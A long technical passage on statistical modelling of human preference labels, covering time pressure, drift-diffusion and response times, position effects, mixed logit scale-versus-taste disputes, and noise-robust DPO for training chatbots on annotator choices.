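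In a second experiment, each of 60 students had a time limit set at the 25th percentile of their own response times in practice. The limits averaged 4.12 seconds. The share of risky choices rose from 34% to 38% and θ from 0.26 to 0.36, again with no credible change in β.

Some pairs in this experiment included a gamble that was worse regardless of a person's attitude to risk. Time pressure made students choose the worse gamble more often both when it was the riskier one (from 3.3% to 9.7%) and when it was the safer one (from 16.8% to 22.5%). A greater taste for risk should have made them choose the worse gamble less often when it was the safer one.

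Some people also appeared to use simpler rules, such as comparing only the worst outcomes of the two gambles. The estimated share who did so rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, but the second increase was not statistically credible. Consistency fell in both experiments even when the model allowed for these rules.

The results are strong evidence against a general change in risk preference, but weaker evidence that the remaining change was random. The model assumes that each person uses the same strategy for every pair under a given time limit, so it would count someone who used a shortcut on only some pairs as inconsistent. It also has no term for screen position, so it would treat a habit of picking the gamble on the left as noise.

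Other research on time pressure and risk has produced conflicting results. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues gathered 213 effect sizes from 83 papers and looked for circumstances that could explain the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may arise because time pressure makes choices more random. For example, Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, found that time pressure reduced risk seeking when people could lose money, with a trend toward more risk seeking when they could gain it. People commonly seek risk when facing losses and avoid it when facing gains, so more random choices (a lower scale) would produce both changes even if preferences stayed the same.

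### The drift-diffusion model

The logit choice model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to explain why a deadline should make choices more random. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model for this, which represents a choice as a running total of noisy evidence.

1. The total starts at a point u, somewhere between a lower boundary at 0 and an upper boundary at H.
2. It moves up at an average rate v, the drift, which stands for the utility difference between the two answers. Random fluctuations with a variance of 1 per unit of time push it up and down along the way.
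3. If the total reaches H first, the annotator picks the better answer. If it reaches 0 first, she picks the other one. The time it takes is her decision time.

The probability that she picks the better answer is

P = (1 − e^(−2vu)) / (1 − e^(−2vH))

If the total starts halfway, at u = H/2, this simplifies to logistic(v × H), which is the logit model with v as the utility difference and H as the scale. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note the same link to the Bradley-Terry model in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

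In this model, the scale measures caution, or how much evidence the annotator requires before choosing. A deadline makes her settle for less evidence. Olschewski and Rieskamp cite Dror, Basola and Busemeyer (1999), who concluded that time pressure lowered the evidence boundary in risky choices but did not test whether preferences changed instead.

### How a deadline can enlarge a position effect

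One way to represent a position effect is to start the total closer to the boundary for the favoured slot. For v = 1 and a head start of 0.2, the table shows how often the annotator picks the better answer before and after a deadline halves H.

| | No deadline (H = 2) | Deadline (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 88% | 73% |
| Better answer in the favoured slot | 93% | 87% |
| Better answer in the other slot | 81% | 52% |
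| Gap between the two orders | 11 points | 35 points |
| Both orders pooled | 87% | 70% |

The head start is 0.2 with or without a deadline, but the deadline reduces the full distance to the favoured boundary from 1 to 0.5, so the head start covers 40% of that distance instead of 20%.

The pooled share falls from 87% to 70% because the scale has halved and the position effect has grown. An analyst who has only the pooled shares is likely to conclude only that hurried annotators are noisier, but one who recorded the slots can measure both changes. Half the sum of the log odds in the two orders, which is v × H, falls from 2 to 1, and half their difference, which is g, rises from 0.53 to 0.91.

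This result depends on where the position effect enters the model. If the annotator has no head start but finds the arguments in the first answer slightly more convincing throughout, position changes the drift, and halving H halves both g and the scale. A drift change of 0.265, which produces the same 11-point gap without a deadline, produces a 10-point gap with one.

Response times can help tell these two cases apart. A head start matters most for quick choices. Among the slowest choices, the better answer would get close to 88% of the picks in either order (with H = 2). If the slot changes the drift instead, the gap between the two orders is the same at every speed.

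### An easy pair or a careless annotator

The model also shows why a fast answer is ambiguous. When the total starts halfway, the average decision time is

H / (2v) × tanh(v × H / 2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A hurried annotator with H = 1 and v = 1 takes 0.23 units of time on average and picks the better answer 73% of the time. A careful annotator with H = 2 takes just as long if the pair is easy enough for v to be about 4.3, and she almost never picks the worse answer.

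Evidence that fast responses are careless comes from surveys. Henninger and Plieninger (2020) note in *Different Styles, Different Times* that fast responses have been associated with low motivation. In *Are Fast Responses More Random?*, Börger (2016) examined an online choice experiment about a UK offshore wind farm, prompted by the worry that "professional respondents" rush through such surveys. Longer response times were associated with a higher scale, even after accounting for respondents' stated certainty. The increase diminished as times grew longer, and at extremely long times the scale fell, perhaps because some respondents had left the survey open while doing something else.

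*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the opposite pattern with chatbot answers. In the study, 300 people compared answers whose text was blurred until the mouse passed over it, and three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Annotators agreed less when reading times were longer, which suggests that people slowed down on difficult pairs.

The two findings are compatible. Börger's analysis already accounts for how much the options differ, so the remaining variation in time may mostly reflect how much care people took. De Langis and colleagues compared texts of varying difficulty and measured agreement between people, which also depends on taste. Analysts therefore have to account for the difficulty of the pair if they use response time to measure care, and for the annotator's usual pace if they use it to measure difficulty.

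### Recovering preferences from response times

Economists have used response times to infer which of two options has the higher average utility, which choice shares alone can't establish. Suppose an annotator usually leans slightly toward A but sometimes strongly prefers B. She may pick A 60% of the time even though B has the higher average utility. The logit model assumes a symmetric error, which rules this case out.

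Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that response times can replace such assumptions if people choose faster when their preference is stronger. In that case, A has the higher average utility if, at every moment after the pair appears, at least as many picks for A as for B have come in. In the example, the strong preferences for B would produce many early B picks, so this condition would fail and the analyst could not conclude that A is preferred. Standard random utility and drift-diffusion models always produce data that meet the condition.

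A position effect can still make this test give a false result. Suppose A and B are equally good, A always comes first, and the first slot has a head start of 0.2 with H = 2. A gets 60% of the picks, and those picks tend to come sooner. The condition is met, so A appears to be preferred. Response times therefore don't replace a record of which option appeared in which slot.

Response times can also separate the scale from the utility difference, which choices alone cannot do. An annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time with v = 1 and H = 2, or with v = 2 and H = 1, but takes a quarter as long in the second case. This assumes that the evidence is equally noisy in both cases and that the analyst can subtract reading time.

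Machine-learning researchers have begun to build on this. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and times in a simplified drift-diffusion model, but assumes that all annotators share one reward function. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) develops estimators for a wider range of models and applies them to choices between earlier and later rewards.

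Echenique and colleagues' method allows annotators to have different preferences, even if nobody knows who gave which answer. Suppose three annotators slightly prefer B (v = −0.5) and one strongly prefers A (v = 3.5), all with H = 2. The average preference is 0.5 in favor of A, but A gets only 45% of the picks. The annotator who prefers A decides more than three times as fast as the others, so her speed indicates how strong her preference is. The method gives more weight to faster answers and recovers the average of 0.5 from a large enough sample.

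A method that uses response times was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, its estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, which was the average of separate estimates for each person. A Bradley-Terry model without response times reached 0.993 to 0.994. These figures correspond to errors of about 4 and 6 degrees in the direction of the two-dimensional preferences, so the standard method was already close.

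With H = 2, a decision at time 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one at time 0.5. This is right if the quick annotator feels strongly, but a careless click gets the same weight, which is a risk for labelling projects. The method also assumes that everyone has the same H and that nobody starts out leaning towards one option, so it doesn't account for differences in caution or this form of position effect. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time.

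*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster choices. With simulated times, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

In simulations based on the drift-diffusion model, where annotators also differed in overall speed, the method predicted 77.7% of choices correctly when it ranked response times within groups, compared with 76.3% for Bradley-Terry, which ignores response times. When the method ranked everyone's times together, treating a fast annotator's seconds like a slow annotator's, its accuracy fell to 69.9%. The article's text describes this pooled version as slightly better than Bradley-Terry, but its table of results shows the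 reverse.

Kaufmann and colleagues applied the method to real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 annotators, grouping the comparisons by annotator and text length. The reward model performed poorly, and they concluded that time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. The recorded times included extra ratings and written justifications, which may have hidden the time spent on the choice itself. Response times may still be useful for chatbot answers, but the gains so far come from simulations and much simpler choices.

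### What speed cut-offs remove

Many projects use response time more crudely, by discarding answers that took less than a minimum time. Suppose 10% of annotators are careless and answer 80% of their pairs in under ten seconds. The other 90% are careful but answer 15% of their pairs that quickly, because one response is plainly bad. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, a ten-second cut-off reduces the share of answers from careless annotators from 10% to 2.5%. But it discards 21.5% of all answers, and careful annotators gave 63% of those.

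The careful answers that a minimum response-time cut-off discards come from the easiest pairs, where annotators are most consistent, so removing them can make careful annotators look noisier than they are. If position gives the favoured slot a head start, the cut-off also removes more picks of that slot than of the other, and the analyst will underestimate how strongly position influenced choices.

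A fixed minimum response time also treats short and long texts unequally. The items in de Langis and colleagues' study ranged from 52 to 825 words. At 250 words a minute, the shortest takes about 12 seconds to read and the longest 198 seconds. A 30-second minimum would exclude someone who read the shortest item twice but accept someone who read only 15% of the longest.

De Langis and colleagues instead excluded trials in which people had read less than 10% of the words, which removed 1.9% of trials. This measures attention more directly, but they note that low coverage can mean either careless reading or a clear-cut decision. An annotator who finds a dangerous mistake in the first line may have no reason to read further.

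Excluding whole annotators avoids some of these problems. In the example, excluding anyone who is fast on more than half of her pairs would separate the two groups almost perfectly once each annotator had judged a hundred pairs. Real annotators do not fall into such distinct groups. Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2017), in *Response time in online stated choice experiments*, studied German anglers' preferences for fishing sites in Denmark and found that response time was related to both the utility weights and the error variance. Excluding fast respondents may therefore change whose tastes the data represent, as well as how noisy they look. Börger, however, found that response time had no systematic effect on estimates of how much people valued the options, though slower answers made these estimates more precise.

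Rettig and Blom (2024) examined whether the length of a text affects how likely online panel members are to read it, and compared their measure of attention with response time. They warn that removing inattentive respondents is likely to bias the remaining sample, and recommend shorter questions that people of different backgrounds and abilities will read carefully. Labelling projects can shorten their instructions, but not always the responses annotators compare.

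A strict time limit also excludes slow annotators. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2019) found that people differ considerably in how well they cope with time pressure, and that those who cope differ from the rest in their behaviour and personal traits. Discarding late answers leaves data that overrepresent people who decide quickly and pairs that are easy to judge. Comparing these data with a full set collected without a timer can suggest a change in preference when only the mix of people or pairs has changed.

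A fast answer is better treated as a reason to check than as proof of carelessness. The project can show the pair again with the order of the responses swapped, and an annotator who answered quickly because the pair was easy should usually pick the same response. Like other repeats, this check misses an annotator who always picks the longer response.

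## Separating differences between annotators from effects within them

An annotator in a hurry may lean toward the first answer, avoid the position she picked in the previous comparison, and still prefer accurate answers to friendly ones. Another annotator may do none of this. When an analyst estimates one effect at a time, the others end up in the noise term or distort the estimate, so it helps to include them all in one model.

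### One model with every term

Let t be the number of pairs that annotator i has already judged. Her choices then follow

log odds of A = s_i × e^(c × t) × (w_i · x) + (g_i + k × t) × z + h × z × y

As before, x lists the differences between A and B on attributes such as accuracy (length can be one of them), and w_i holds her weight for each. Her scale is s_i at the start of the session, and c makes it rise or fall over the session. Her position effect is g_i, and k makes it grow or fade. The last term is her tendency to repeat or avoid the slot she picked in the previous comparison.

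Suppose an annotator's tastes always favour A by 1.5, and she has a steady position effect of 1 favouring the first slot. Her scale starts at 1 and falls by about 0.5% per pair (c = −0.005), and she tends to switch slots from one pair to the next (h = −0.5). If A comes first in her opening pair, she picks it 92.4% of the time. After 100 pairs, if she has just picked the first slot, she picks A 80.4% of the time when it comes first and 60.1% when it comes second.

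Each term needs its own kind of variation in the data.

| Term | Variation that identifies it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes (s_i × w_i) | One annotator's picks across pairs that trade one attribute against another | Without annotator identifiers, stable disagreement looks like noise |
| Scale (s_i) alone | None in the choices; it takes an assumption or other data | An annotator who chooses consistently looks the same as one who cares more about everything |
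| Position effect (g_i) | Her picks when the better answer comes first and when it comes second | Without recorded slots, her tastes seem weaker |
| Session terms (c and k) | Comparable pairs that come early for some annotators and late for others | With one order for everyone, the change looks like a property of the late pairs |
| Lagged term (h) | Whether she repeats a slot more often than g_i and slow drift predict | Without the recorded order of pairs, the habit looks like noise |
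| Random noise | Her answers to the same pair under the same recorded conditions | Without repeats, a taste for something missing from x looks like noise |

An analyst can fit the model without repeats, but will then misjudge the noise. If an annotator dislikes a phrase in one answer and x has no entry for it, her choice will look random. Only repeating the comparison can show that she would make the same choice again.

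The model also needs many judgments from each annotator. If she judges 40 evenly matched pairs with a position effect of 1, the standard error of her estimated g is about 0.36, and the model must also estimate her tastes from the same 40 answers.

### Mixed logit

The usual solution is the mixed logit model, which Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, set out in general form. The analyst assumes that annotators' weights come from a distribution, such as a normal curve, and estimates its average, its spread and the correlations between weights. The probability of one annotator's whole record is

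P(record) = average over the distribution of [P(pick 1) × P(pick 2) × … × P(pick T)]

Because an annotator applies the same weights to every pair, the analyst must multiply the probabilities of that annotator's picks before averaging across annotators. Suppose each pair has a more accurate answer and a friendlier one. Half of annotators favour the accurate answer by 2 in log odds, and the other half favour the friendlier one by 2. Accurate answers get 50% of the picks overall, but an annotator who judges two pairs picks the accurate answer both times with a probability of 39.5%, compared with 25% if everyone picked at random. The analyst needs annotator identifiers to detect this difference, because without them the data show only the overall 50%.

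The position effect, g, can also have a distribution across annotators. If the assumed distribution is about right, this model largely avoids the false slot-switching that comes from estimating g separately for each annotator in short sequences.

Hess and Train cite a theorem by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any choice model as closely as the analyst likes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* warns that practitioners often misread this result. The theorem holds only if the weights have the right distribution, and most applications assume a normal one.

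### The dispute over scale and taste

That warning is part of an argument for modelling scale separately. Louviere and others had claimed that much of the variation between consumers is in scale, meaning that all of a person's weights are larger or smaller together. A normal distribution represents this badly because, even if the weights are perfectly correlated, it lets some people's weights change sign, which multiplying by a positive scale never does.

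The generalised model therefore gives each person a positive scale σ, drawn from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), as well as her own tastes. In its simplest form, each weight is

σ × (average weight + her deviation from it)

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues compared their generalized multinomial logit, which lets scale vary between people, with a mixed logit with normally distributed weights. They used ten surveys, on subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery. On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, a model with a random scale scored best in all ten surveys. In three of them, the best model was a version in which people differ only in scale. Models with a random scale better described people who decide almost entirely by one attribute and people who choose nearly at random.

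Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that better fit does not show that people differ in scale. Choices reveal only the product of scale and taste, both for each person and for the whole sample. A mixed logit with correlated weights already allows some people to have larger weights on everything. Multiplying a normal distribution by a lognormal one also produces a more flexible shape, which may fit better for reasons unrelated to scale.

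They illustrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danish travellers, apparently the same people Hess and colleagues tested for fatigue in their two Danish samples. Each choice was between two routes that differed in time and cost.

| Distribution of the two weights | Correlated weights | Random scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | No | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal | Yes | Yes | 6 | −9,347.3 |
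| Lognormal | No | No | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Lognormal | No | Yes | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal | Yes | No | 5 | −9,326.7 |

With normal weights, adding one parameter for scale improves the log-likelihood by 307, which looks like overwhelming evidence that people differ in scale. With lognormal weights, adding a random scale gives the same fit as letting the weights be correlated, apart from simulation error, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. The two are therefore the same model, even though one describes travellers who differ enormously in scale and the other describes travellers who don't differ in scale at all.

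Forcing all the variation into the scale, so that everyone had the same relative tastes, distorted the results. The estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner.

Hess and Train give an example in which a correlation between two weights could have three causes. People who respond strongly to rebates on appliances may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, no analysis of the choices can divide it among the three causes. In most applications, the generalised model assumes that tastes are uncorrelated, so with five attributes it replaces ten possible correlations with a single scale parameter, which then absorbs correlation from any source. Choice Modelling Academy's *Day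 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025) tells students that a model with correlated weights allows for scale differences but "cannot disentangle" them.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* acknowledges that differences between people in the size of their errors are observationally equivalent to differences in weights that all rise or fall in proportion. The model's defenders can still claim that this proportional pattern is real in many datasets and that a single parameter describes it. The model may also predict choices well, but Hess, Rose and Train are right that the pattern does not reveal its cause.

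Omitted position effects are one possible cause. As shown earlier, a position effect of 2 can halve an annotator's estimated scale when the order is random and nobody records it. If she gives accuracy and friendliness the same weight of 1.5, pairs that differ by one unit in only one of these qualities will give an estimated weight of 0.73 for each. Both estimates shrink by the same proportion, so a model with a random scale would fit her choices well, even though her true scale is no lower than anyone else's.

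Adding a term for the slot solves this only if the position effect can also vary between annotators. Hess and Rose point out that scale multiplies every coefficient, including the constants for particular options, so fixing one of those constants across annotators amounts to assuming that they all have the same scale.

They recommend learning about scale itself by linking it to something measured, such as a feature of the task, or by using a second source of data on the quality of a person's answers. Response times could serve this purpose if the drift-diffusion model holds. If an annotator's tastes stay the same, a change in her scale is also easier to detect than a difference in scale between two annotators.

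### How differences in taste distort a trend

Studies of learning and fatigue rely on changes within each person, but most estimate a single trend for everyone. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) argue that unobserved differences in taste and scale help explain why such studies disagree. Accounting for these differences can change the size of the estimated learning and fatigue effects.

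Suppose half of the annotators like detailed answers and half mildly dislike them, so their log odds of choosing the more detailed answer are 3 and −1 respectively. By the end of the session, everyone has learned the task and their log odds have doubled, to 6 and −2.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the detailed answer, annotators who like detail | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Share for the detailed answer, annotators who dislike it | 26.9% | 11.9% |
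| Pooled share | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| Pooled log odds | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The pooled log odds have almost halved, so anyone fitting a model that assumes all annotators share the same preferences would infer severe fatigue, even though every annotator has become more consistent. The pooled value fell because the annotators who like detail already chose the more detailed response close to 100% of the time and had little room to rise, while the others moved further below 50%.

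Something similar may have happened among the Danish non-commuters. Their scale seemed to fall in the simple logit but rose in the mixed logit, though their weakening preference for the left-hand route also affected those estimates.

### Annotators who change at different times

A mixed logit with a common trend still assumes that everyone learns and tires on the same schedule. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020) drop this assumption in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*. In their model, each person passes through phases with different scales. The phases follow a Markov process, so the chance of moving to another phase depends only on the current one.

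The model's main version has three phases. People may start out answering at random because they are still learning, then choose according to their tastes, and later answer at random again because they are tired. They can move forward through these phases but not back. The model can separate these changes from taste because it holds each person's tastes constant and fixes the scale at 1 in the middle phase.

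Castelein and colleagues tested the Markov model on simulated surveys, each with 1,000 people who made 15 choices between two options. At the start, 20% were still learning, 70% chose by their tastes and 10% were already tired. A weight whose true average was 1.00 was estimated at 0.76 by an ordinary mixed logit, 0.94 by a model with one trend in scale for everyone, and 1.00 by the Markov model.

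The ordinary mixed logit also produced correlations between tastes that were not in the simulation, including one of 0.21 where the true value was zero. People who answered at random for more of the survey seemed to care less about everything. The model thus represented changes within people as stable differences between them, of the kind the generalised model would attribute to scale.

Allowing for a trend can also cause errors when no trend exists. In simulations where nobody's scale changed, the common-trend model overestimated the same weight at 1.17, because it uses the task with the lowest estimated noise as its standard, and that estimate is low partly by chance. The Markov model estimated the weight at 1.02. When the true process had more phases than the model allowed, all three models underestimated the weights, but the Markov model's error was the smallest.

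Castelein and colleagues then analysed a Dutch survey in which people made 18 choices, each between two meals that differed in price, cooking time, taste and healthiness. One group of 1,206 people saw a plain label for health, such as "unhealthy". Two other groups saw the amounts of calories, fat and salt, with or without an explanation of what counts as healthy.

| Model (group with health labels) | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Weight on "healthy" |
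|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit | 44 | −10,560 | 4.96 |
| Mixed logit with a common trend in scale | 61 | −10,524 | 6.36 |
| Markov model | 48 | −10,483 | 6.43 |

The Markov model fits best despite having 13 fewer parameters than the common-trend model, which is good evidence that people change at different times. It estimates that 17% of this group began by answering at random and continued for about five tasks on average. Among people who saw nutrient amounts, 22% of those given an explanation began by answering at random, compared with 27% of those without one. Fatigue was rarer, with about 5% of the group with labels answering at random from tiredness by the last task.

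The evidence doesn't fully support the names of the phases. The mixed logit's 44 parameters are eight average weights and 36 variances and covariances, so the model has no term for the side on which a meal appeared. If the better meal was equally likely to be on either side, someone who clicked left for the first five tasks would count as choosing at random. Hess and colleagues found that position effects can be strongest in the first task, so some of the "learners" may have been choosing by position. Someone whose tastes changed during the survey could also look random for a while, because the model assumes that tastes are fixed.

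Unusual tastes can also make an annotator look random. Fok and colleagues analysed a survey in which 2,261 Dutch people ranked 16 political goals, and concluded that 4% could not reliably pick even their top goal. When Castelein and colleagues later reanalysed the survey and allowed preferences to differ between people, the estimate fell to about zero. A labelling project that removes its most random-looking annotators may be removing those who disagree with the majority.

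### Experts who favoured option A

The most obvious hint that position affects annotators differently is that they choose one slot at different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting compared pictures side by side, choosing A, B or a tie. Five specialists judged each of three categories, such as landscapes. The specialists' rates of choosing A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, and their rates of declaring a tie from 0% to 25.7%.

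Chance does not explain a range of 17 percentage points among the 15 experts. Each expert judged 612 pairs on five qualities, such as composition and brushwork, making 3,060 judgments. If each pair is counted once, the standard error of each expert's rate is 2.0 points, and 15 experts with identical habits would typically spread over about 7 points. If every judgment is counted as independent, the standard error is 0.9 points and the typical spread is about 3. Chance could explain the range if each expert had judged only 50 pairs, which is the number of paintings in each category, because the standard error would then be about 7 points and the typical spread 25.

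A position effect might, if the software assigned the paintings to slots at random. In evenly matched pairs without ties, rates of 52.8% and 70.0% would correspond to g values of 0.11 and 0.85. If every pair instead had log odds of 2 or −2, the g values would be about 0.27 and 1.7.

However, Zhao and colleagues do not say in their account of the annotation procedure how they assigned the slots, and there are other possible explanations for the rates. If the better painting was usually in slot A, everyone should choose A more than half the time, and the most consistent experts should choose it most. Suppose A held the better painting in 80% of pairs. An expert with a 95% chance of picking the better painting in either slot would choose A 77% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would choose it 62% of the time. The two would differ in scale, with no position effect. The three panels also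 judged different pairs, and ties reduce the share left for A.

The experts' repeated judgments do not resolve this question. Each expert judged 30 pairs a second time, at least ten pairs later, and their rates of agreement with their earlier answers ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%. If each pair counts once, the highest and lowest rates among 15 equally consistent experts would typically differ by about 20 percentage points by chance alone, so the observed range may not reflect any difference in consistency. Zhao and colleagues also don't say whether the two items in a pair switched sides when the pair was repeated.

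Zhao and colleagues found that experts agreed more about the ranking of paintings when they compared pairs than when they rated each painting separately, with coefficients of agreement of 0.795 and 0.697. If all five members of a panel saw the same painting in slot A, a shared lean toward that slot could have raised the pairwise figure. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the individual judgments. If the release includes the slots, and these vary independently of the paintings' quality, an analyst could estimate g for each expert.

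### False preference types

Some researchers hope to learn from disagreement between annotators instead of averaging it away. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Siththaranjan and others recognise that annotators may disagree because their values differ. Proposed methods include personalised reward models and models that predict a distribution of rewards. These methods can fail if a presentation effect divides annotators in the same way that differing values would.

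Suppose a new chatbot is friendlier than an old one, and the software always puts the new chatbot's answers first. Every annotator has the same mild preference for friendliness, with log odds of 0.5. Half of them lean toward the first slot (g = 1) and half toward the second (g = −1). The first-slot annotators pick the friendlier answer 81.8% of the time and the others 37.8%.

Fitting a model with two preference types will produce one group that appears to like friendliness, with log odds of 1.5, and another that appears to dislike it, with log odds of −0.5. The statistical evidence for this split will be strong. With 50 annotators and 40 pairs each, it improves the log-likelihood by about 175 on average. Repeating pairs in the same order will also seem to confirm the split, because each annotator's preference will look stable. A developer might then train a curt chatbot for the second group,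 even though everyone in it would have preferred the friendlier one.

If the software randomises the slots, the false types disappear. Both groups' estimated log odds become 0.40, which has the right sign but is too low because of attenuation. Adding the recorded slot and an individual g to the model brings the estimates back to 0.5.

Randomising the order of answers makes such an extreme case less likely, but it balances the slots only over many pairs, and methods that learn annotator types often have few answers from each person. If an annotator judges ten pairs, there is an 11% chance that the friendlier answer will land in the same slot at least eight times. An annotator who strongly favours one slot will then seem to have a preference about friendliness. Randomisation also doesn't help with length, so annotators who weigh length differently can still seem to have different tastes in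 content.

Differences between annotators are harder to separate from effects within them when a dataset has no annotator identifiers. Researchers can still fit two types of annotator to such data, but they can't check whether the same people take the same side from one pair to the next.

Even a stable difference between annotators may come from different definitions rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each will pass every repeat test, in either order, and a joint model will correctly assign the differences to w_i. If the annotators would agree once they shared a definition, the remedy is clearer instructions. Building a separate chatbot for each group would preserve the misunderstanding.

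## Choosing and combining remedies in a labelling study

Clearer instructions can settle what "helpful" means, but they won't stop an annotator from leaning toward the first answer. A project can respond to effects of that kind by randomising or counterbalancing the presentation, modelling an effect it has recorded, excluding annotators or answers, or collecting more labels.

The table shows these remedies applied to the earlier example, in which s × d is 1.5 and every annotator has a position effect of 1. Without any remedy, everyone sees A first and the estimated log odds are 2.5.

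| Remedy | Estimate (true value 1.5) | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels | 2.5 | Independent errors | Any effect that annotators share |
| Excluding inconsistent annotators | 2.5 | Careless answers, if the rule finds them | Effects in everyone who stays |
| Randomising the slots | 1.23 | A built-in advantage for one answer, on average | Attenuation, and chance imbalance on single pairs |
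| Counterbalancing the slots | 1.23 | A built-in advantage for one answer, on every pair | Attenuation |
| Counterbalancing, then modelling the recorded slot | 1.5 | Attenuation as well | Effects that nobody recorded or that the model describes wrongly |

Only the last row gives the right answer, and it combines two remedies: collecting labels in both orders and including a record of the slots in the model. None of the rows corrects for length, which needs a separate adjustment.

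The row on exclusion assumes identical annotators, so it doesn't matter who is excluded. With real annotators, exclusion can also change whose tastes the data represent, and a speed cut-off discards many careful answers to easy pairs. Replacing failed answers does less damage. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 students and researchers compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. For one attention check, they had to identify which version showed the advertisement earlier. When someone failed a check, a second round of annotation replaced the record, so the pair stayed in the data.

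### More labels from the same groups

Suppose a shared influence moves the share of labels favouring one item in a pair from 50% to 53%, as in the illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error is 1.6 points and the typical total error is 3.4 points. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, but the total error is still 3.0 points. Extra labels also make the wrong result look more certain. At 10,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 54% and excludes the true value of 50%.

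Labels from people who work under the same conditions may not even reduce the standard error much. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation is assumed, since nobody has measured it for preference labelling. By the same formula, hiring 10,000 people into the same five groups would raise the equivalent number of independent annotators only to 50, while dividing the original 1,000 into fifty separate groups of 20 would raise it to 345. If shared conditions are a concern, a project should therefore recruit from more places before increasing the number of annotators.

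### Training methods that expect random mistakes

Some developers leave the labels as they are and train with a method that tolerates mistakes. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put errors at 20% to 40% of labels in common datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between chatbot replies. A flagged label may be a slip, a minority taste or the result of a presentation effect.

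Most of these methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability ε, below one half, of being the reverse of the true one. They compare two ways of allowing for this. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, mixes in some of the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for the opposite label:

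smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) + ε × loss(label reversed)

Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts that loss instead:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss provably equals, on average, the loss that clean labels would have given. However, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

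In one experiment, a language model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random. Plain DPO then reached an average reward of 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as with clean labels. Robust DPO therefore works when label errors are random, as it assumes.

To see what happens when it doesn't, let q be A's recorded share. A model flexible enough to fit each pair will converge to a share of ε + (1 − 2ε) × q with label smoothing and (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) with robust DPO. Smoothing moves every share toward 50%, and robust DPO moves it away from 50%. The table shows the resulting log odds when the developer sets ε to 10%.

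| What happened | True log odds of A | A's recorded share | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 1.5 | 75.4% | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| Position effect of 1, random order | 1.5 | 77.3% | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.67 |
| Equally good answers, A longer, length effect of 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| B slightly better, A always first, position effect of 1 | −0.5 | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

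In the random-order row, a smaller ε of 7% would give the right answer, but as with the swapping error, no single rate suits every pair. In the last two rows, robust DPO increases the error, because it treats the longer answer's 73% as a preference weakened by random mistakes and raises it to compensate. Neither method can move a share across 50%, so neither can correct a pair where a shared effect has reversed the majority.

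Some carelessness fits the assumption of random noise. An annotator who decides a random fifth of her pairs by coin toss has a flip rate of 10%. So does one who clicks left on a random fifth of them, provided that the software randomised which response appeared on the left. Robust DPO is a reasonable remedy for both.

### Flips that depend on the pair

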